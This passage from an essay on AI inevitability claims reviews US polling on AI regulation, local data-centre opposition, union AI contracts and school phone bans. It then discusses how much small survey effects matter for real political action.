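The next relevant results may come from *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), an experiment registered in June with 1,500 planned participants. It compares a video about technology that replaces workers with one about technology that makes workers more productive. The results will help explain what people want from government, but the experiment does not vary whether participants think the outcome can be changed.

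### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans have been hearing for years that nobody can stop AI, but most still want the government to do more to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of the 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain this, since 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% wanted more regulation.

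People can also oppose a technology they expect. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, yet 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe. These shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents held both views. If the two views were unrelated, about 31% would have held both.

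Poll answers about competition with China depend on how the question is worded. In April 2026, most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But a survey in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggested that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for America to lead. Voters can want the country to lead and still choose safety when a poll has them pick one.

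Some of these polls come from groups that campaign for regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, found that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative it offered. A campaign group can pick alternatives that favor its case, but the Annenberg survey supports the same conclusion, as does the preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found in most of the seven countries they studied.

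This counts against the idea that inevitability claims have made most Americans content with AI. It does not prove reactance, since people may want rules simply because they have seen harm or fear it.

### Data centres, contracts and phones

In message tests with 1,063 people, *AI risk communication for public mobilization* found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and the risk of human extinction the least. This fits the finding that people resist restrictions that affect them personally. Much of the organised opposition that has achieved something also concerns matters that directly affect people's lives.

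In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, of which only $18 billion was blocked. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents protested about its use of water and electricity. The residents' opposition led the developer to choose a cooling system designed to use far less water, but the developer still pursued the project on the same site, outside the city's authority.

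Most union wins on AI have limited how employers use it. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that stopped studios from requiring them to use AI and made studios disclose any AI-generated material they gave to writers. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Neither union kept AI out of film-making. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went further in early 2025 with a six-year contract that rules out fully automated terminals. All three groups could halt an industry by stopping work, which most workers cannot do. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

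The school phone bans that Eisikovits cited have spread further. Florida passed the first statewide law in 2023, and more than 30 states had restrictions by the end of 2025. Pew found that support for banning phones in class rose from 68% of adults in autumn 2024 to 74% the following summer. Laurin's field studies would predict such a rise as the bans took effect, though support may also have grown because parents liked the results.

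The results of school phone bans are mixed. In a large Florida school district, the economists David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban and test scores improved slightly in the second. A study of 30 English schools found that students' mental wellbeing was no better where the rules were strict. Legislators restricted phones, which nearly every teenager owned, without waiting for proof of large benefits.

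The first school phone bans may also have made later ones easier. Laurin and colleagues suggested in 2012 that people in the Middle East had rationalised their governments' actions while those governments seemed permanent, and became defiant after similar governments fell. A school that banned phones may have shown parents elsewhere, on a much smaller scale, that something that seemed permanent could change. This is conjecture, and growing evidence of harm to teenagers could explain the spread of the bans equally well.

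### From a survey answer to a society

A change of three percentage points in a survey is a weak basis for claims about a whole society. Participants have to read the message, which they might ignore outside a survey, and the effect may be gone within weeks. People also say they will act more often than they do. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3% did, partly because the link came at the end of the survey. The researchers calculate that 3% would amount to 6.8 million signatures across the United States, but a real campaign would first have to get its petition in front of every adult in the country.

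The experiments could also understate the effect of inevitability claims. People in the comparison groups had been hearing for years that AI is unstoppable, so one more statement may have added little. Those years of repetition might have had a large effect that a short survey could not detect.

Whether a small effect matters depends on how people make the decision. An optimistic message reduced willingness to sign a petition from 45% to 42%. If it reduced attendance at a council meeting about a data centre by the same proportion, 20 of the 300 residents who planned to go would stay at home, and the council probably wouldn't notice. But in Austria's 1978 referendum on nuclear power, about half a percent of voters would have reversed the result by changing their minds.

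Inevitability claims may influence officials more than the public. Senator Blumenthal, for example, left the AI hearings thinking that a pause was unfeasible. Lobbying and the Senate's voting rules may explain more of the gap between public opinion and federal law than these claims do, but researchers could test the claims' effect. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and the bills they sponsor are public. Researchers could send legislators one of two accurate briefings, one stressing how hard AI is to stop and the other stressing what states can still decide, and count the bills each group then sponsors.
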